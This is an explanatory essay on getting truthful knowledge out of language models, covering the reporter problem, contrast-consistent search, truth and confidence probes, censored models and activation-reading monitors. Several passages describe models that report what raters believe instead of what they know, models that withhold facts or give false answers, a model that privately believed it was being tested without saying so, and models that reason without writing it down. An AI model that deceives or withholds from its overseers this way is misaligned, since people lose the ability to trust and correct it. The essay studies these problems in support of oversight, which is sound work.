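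Some actions produce good footage without protecting the diamond, because someone has tampered with the camera. The predictor has to account for the tampering to predict that footage correctly, so it has the information people need. They could try to extract that information by training an extra part of the model, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

People can only train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those:

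- The direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe, and says that.

The human simulator and the direct translator both answer "yes" when the diamond is plainly there and "no" when it is plainly gone. They differ when the diamond is missing but the footage looks fine, and nobody can label those cases correctly. Mistakes in the labels make things worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and so gets a better training score than the direct translator.

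Suppose a model has learned from port records that a canal opened in 1869, but everyone who rates its answers believes it opened in 1867. A direct translator would report 1869 with the model's own confidence, while a human simulator would report 1867 with the raters' confidence.

### Agreement and disagreement between forms

A human simulator can report its confidence very consistently. It could give "1867, 95%" in a short reply, state 1867 without hedging in a six-paragraph answer, and give 5% to the claim that the canal did not open in 1867. These reports would meet the first three conditions for a stable belief, since they hold when the form of the question changes, respond to changes in its content, and are consistent with each other. They would fail only the fourth condition, and only if an analyst found a task in which the model relied on 1869.

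Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing a reporter for inconsistent answers. For example, a thief might put a fake screen in front of the camera in two nearly identical burglaries, with the screen later tearing in only one, so that a viewer can see the trick. A simple human simulator would report tampering only in that case, and the difference could expose it. But training against such differences might produce a reporter that is only good at looking consistent. They suspect that some way to cheat always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. They also say that their argument is far from conclusive, and that some check might make honesty the easiest way to pass. In 2021 Christiano estimated about a 50% chance of solving the problem in the worst case, that is, however training happens to shape the model.

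Agreement across question forms can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, since both can answer consistently. Disagreement is more informative, because a direct translator should give the same answer when the fact and the model's evidence stay the same. Suppose a model answers 1867 to users who say they have no reference book, and 1869 to users who say they have one open. Only the users' ability to check the answer differs, and a human simulator would respond to that difference.

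Most disagreements are less revealing, because any of the ordinary question-form effects could cause them.

### Reading truth from internal activity

Another approach is to look for knowledge inside the model. As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. To build a truth probe, an analyst chooses weights that give high values to true statements and low values to false ones. An uncertainty probe could instead predict whether the model's answer is correct, or whether its repeated answers agree.

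Researchers usually choose the weights using examples with known answers. But people supply those answers, so the probe may learn to detect what people believe, which is the same problem the human simulator poses.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this with a method called contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. It takes a yes-or-no question, such as "Did the Suez Canal open in 1869?", and attaches "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another. It records the model's activations for both versions and subtracts the average for each kind of ending, so that the probe can't simply detect the word "Yes". It then looks for weights that minimize

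loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probe's values for the two versions. The first term is small if the values add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its denial should. Values of 0.5 and 0.5 would satisfy that term without saying anything, so the other term rewards the probe for committing to one side. Values of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

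The loss is zero whether the two answers get values of 1 and 0 or 0 and 1, so the method sorts answers into two groups without identifying which group is true. Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling of the groups gave the higher accuracy.

Across ten sets of questions and five models, the probe, which was trained without labels, was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted to remove any general preference for one option, were right 67.2% of the time. The probe's accuracy varied about half as much between prompts (a standard deviation of 3.2 points against 6.1). A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained much information that the unlabelled method missed. These models are all from 2022 or earlier, but the idea that truth might be read from activations without labels prompted much of the later work.

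### What else a probe can find

The method assumes that few things inside a model other than truth behave consistently under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can meet this condition by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. A probe that gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" when the number is even, and the reverse when it is odd, has a loss of zero. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

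They used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. When they added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the probes had learned to detect the added word instead. In another version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. (They may only have detected whether her word matched the proposed answer, as Farquhar and colleagues point out.)

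In a subtler test, the prompt described Alice as someone who always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but didn't state her answer to the question. Almost half of the probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, still predicted her answers about companies.

The probes also varied with the prompt when no distraction had been deliberately added. On questions about common misconceptions, adding an instruction to interpret each question literally made the probes on Chinchilla more accurate. The differences were less systematic in other models. Still, the method gives no way to identify the right prompt, so an analyst without an answer key wouldn't know which probe to trust.

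Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same problem. Representing what various groups of people believe helps a model predict human writing, and those beliefs are usually consistent too. Adding more consistency conditions might therefore rule out irrelevant features, such as the presence of the word "banana", without distinguishing the model's own knowledge from its representation of what someone else believes.

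Training a probe with labels removes most of the arbitrary features, but the result depends heavily on which labels are used. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) trained two probes on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, one to predict how often the model answers correctly and one to predict its stated confidence. On new examples, the first explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the second explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The two probes relied on nearly unrelated directions in the model's activations (a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

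A probe trained on confidence ratings detects the rating the model is about to give, which could reflect a readiness to stand by the answer rather than an estimate of its truth. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* found that altering the model's activations just before the answer had little effect on stated confidence.

The similarity between the two directions also depended on the form of the request. When the researchers derived the directions by contrasting high and low cases, the similarity was +0.26 with a prompt for only a rating and −0.63 with a prompt for an answer and a rating together.

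### Three patterns of report and probe

Despite these objections, a probe can still help explain why a report changes. Suppose an analyst places the sentence "The Suez Canal opened in 1869" in a short reply and in a long answer, and records the model's stated confidence and a truth probe's value in each. The analyst should read the probe before the model writes its rating, because otherwise the probe may only pick up the number on the page. These invented results show three possible patterns:

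| Pattern | Stated, short reply | Stated, long answer | Probe, short reply | Probe, long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 95% | 93% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Report varies, probe holds | 95% | 60% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Both vary | 95% | 60% | 0.94 | 0.58 |

If a model's internal reading and its stated answer both stay the same however the question is asked, the simplest explanation is a stable belief that the model reports faithfully. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe of Gemma 3 27B's internal representations on basic facts, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. The probe's readings for these facts stayed roughly the same at several points in long conversations on other subjects. Because the researchers supplied both the right and the wrong answer to each question,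 the test doesn't show what Gemma would have said itself. As for stated answers, most of the models that Burns and colleagues tested kept answering correctly after a series of wrong answers to other questions.

Even a complete match between a probe and the model's report wouldn't rule out a human simulator. On well-known facts, the truth, the model's belief and most people's view are the same, so the probe and the report could agree because both track common opinion. Facts that many people get wrong make a better test, especially if the model demonstrably uses the right answer in some task.

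A result looks most like latent knowledge when the model's report changes but the probe's output stays the same. Burns and colleagues found an example in UnifiedQA, the only model whose answers became clearly less accurate after the misleading series. Its accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model apparently imitated the wrong answers even though its activations still separated right from wrong. However, these figures are averages over many questions, so the probe's output may have changed from right to wrong on some facts and from wrong to right on others.

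*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found a similar contrast between question sets. A probe trained only on trivia questions had nearly the same calibration error on another set, while the error of stated confidence more than doubled. The probe got worse too on harder sets, such as SimpleQA's obscure facts. Kale found that probes nearly halved the calibration error of stated confidence on factual recall and logic. Part of that improvement can come from learning how often the model is right, but AUROC also rose by 0.09 to 0.15, so the activations evidently contain information about correctness that stated confidence leaves out.

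If only the reply format changes, a probe could also stay steady because it responds to the words of the question, regardless of what the AI system represents as true. This is a real risk, since Ghosh and colleagues found that a simple model based on the question's words did at least as well as an early-layer probe in 9 of 11 tests on factual recall. Running such a model alongside the probe would show how much of the stability the wording explains.

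When a question's form and wording both vary, the form has the larger effect. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements but kept their content the same, by adding typos, rearranging the word order or translating them into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which reverses whether they are true. They tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, truth probes started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements and got steadily worse as the text became less like ordinary writing. P(True), which comes from the model's output, fell more steeply.

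The researchers trained new probes on the altered statements, so the decline isn't just a failure of old probes on unfamiliar text. It also occurred on questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. Performance was more fragile in some subjects, such as history, than in others, such as marketing.

These results are evidence against a stable belief, but a garbled or badly translated sentence is also harder to understand. A person would be less sure of it too, despite knowing just as much about the subject. Fairer tests would use fluent paraphrases or place the same sentence in a short and a long answer.

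Lampinen and colleagues found a more dramatic change. They replayed a conversation in which an AI system gradually comes to claim that it is conscious. By the end, the probe marked as true the answers it had earlier marked as false for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). The same happened with a conversation about chakras in which the model calls itself a god. The researchers had trained the probe to stay accurate when a prompt told the model to give opposite answers, so it wasn't merely detecting which answer the model was supposed to give.

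The model's assessment may have changed, or the model may have been role-playing. Role-play fits some of the evidence better. In a scripted argument between two AI systems about whether they are conscious, the readings swung back and forth, which looks more like taking each side in turn than weighing evidence. But a clearly labelled science fiction story had a much weaker effect, so not all fiction affects the readings equally. An analyst could test the role-play explanation by ending the role-play and checking whether the original reading returns.

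The probe's output can also change while the report stays the same. The probe is then the first thing to doubt, particularly if the analyst trained it on one wording. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) studied models trained to give wrong answers. It found an "honesty direction" that worked almost perfectly on the original questions, with an AUROC of at least 0.9997. On paraphrases, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, barely above chance, in all five model types. A near-perfect score can therefore reflect little more than the wording of the probe's training questions.

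### Models that withhold facts

Most tests of these methods use models that researchers trained to lie or keep a secret, and such models may be unusually easy to catch. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) instead uses models whose developers trained them to avoid certain politically sensitive subjects. Two Qwen3 models often gave false answers on these subjects but occasionally gave correct ones, so they had at least some of the knowledge.

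The researchers asked 90 questions and counted how many known facts the models revealed. They tried several ways of encouraging honesty, including further training on honest answers about unrelated subjects and showing a model examples of its own truthful answers. In the most striking case, the extra training raised the share of facts that one model revealed over ten replies from 26% to 73%. The training data didn't cover the sensitive subjects, so the facts must already have been in the model. The best methods also worked on larger models such as DeepSeek R1, but none eliminated false answers.

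Some of these methods may have worked without teaching the models to be honest. Training on ordinary chat data also made the answers more truthful, and so did filling the prompt with unrelated conversations. Both may simply have weakened the models' habit of withholding information.

The models could also recognize their own falsehoods. When the researchers presented a model's reply as another system's work and asked whether it was accurate, the model judged it almost as well as an uncensored model did. When asked whether its own last reply had been inaccurate, the smaller Qwen3 model did badly, confessing more often after truthful replies than after false ones. The form of the question therefore determined whether the models revealed what they knew. This is a practical reason to check whether different forms of a question give conflicting results, since an auditor who asked only for answers,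 or only for confessions, would have missed much of that knowledge.

Probes also detected the false replies, although their training data was unrelated to the sensitive subjects. They did about as well as the model's own judgment in the smaller model and worse in the larger one, but they took less compute to run.

This success doesn't solve the problem that Christiano and colleagues described. The researchers knew the right answers, and so do many of the people whose writing the models learned from. A direct translator and a simulator of a well-informed person would therefore have revealed the same facts. Their answers would differ only on something that the model had worked out and no person knew. The researchers also favoured questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, so facts that a model never states may be harder to recover.

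### Translating activations into text

A probe tests for one thing the analyst chose in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a more open-ended tool developed at Anthropic. One copy of a language model turns activations into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

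No person rates the descriptions, which removes one of the pressures that would produce a human simulator. But training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions either, and a description could help with the reconstruction while being wrong about what the model believes. When the researchers used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and they checked these findings with independent methods. For a disputed confidence report, a description such as "expects the user to prefer 1867" would suggest what to test but wouldn't prove what the model knows.

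Anthropic has since put more of its interpretability work into detecting what models don't say. Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research that could help with safety within about 18 months and spends less effort on fully explaining how models work. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, so reading a model's words may reveal less than it used to. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.
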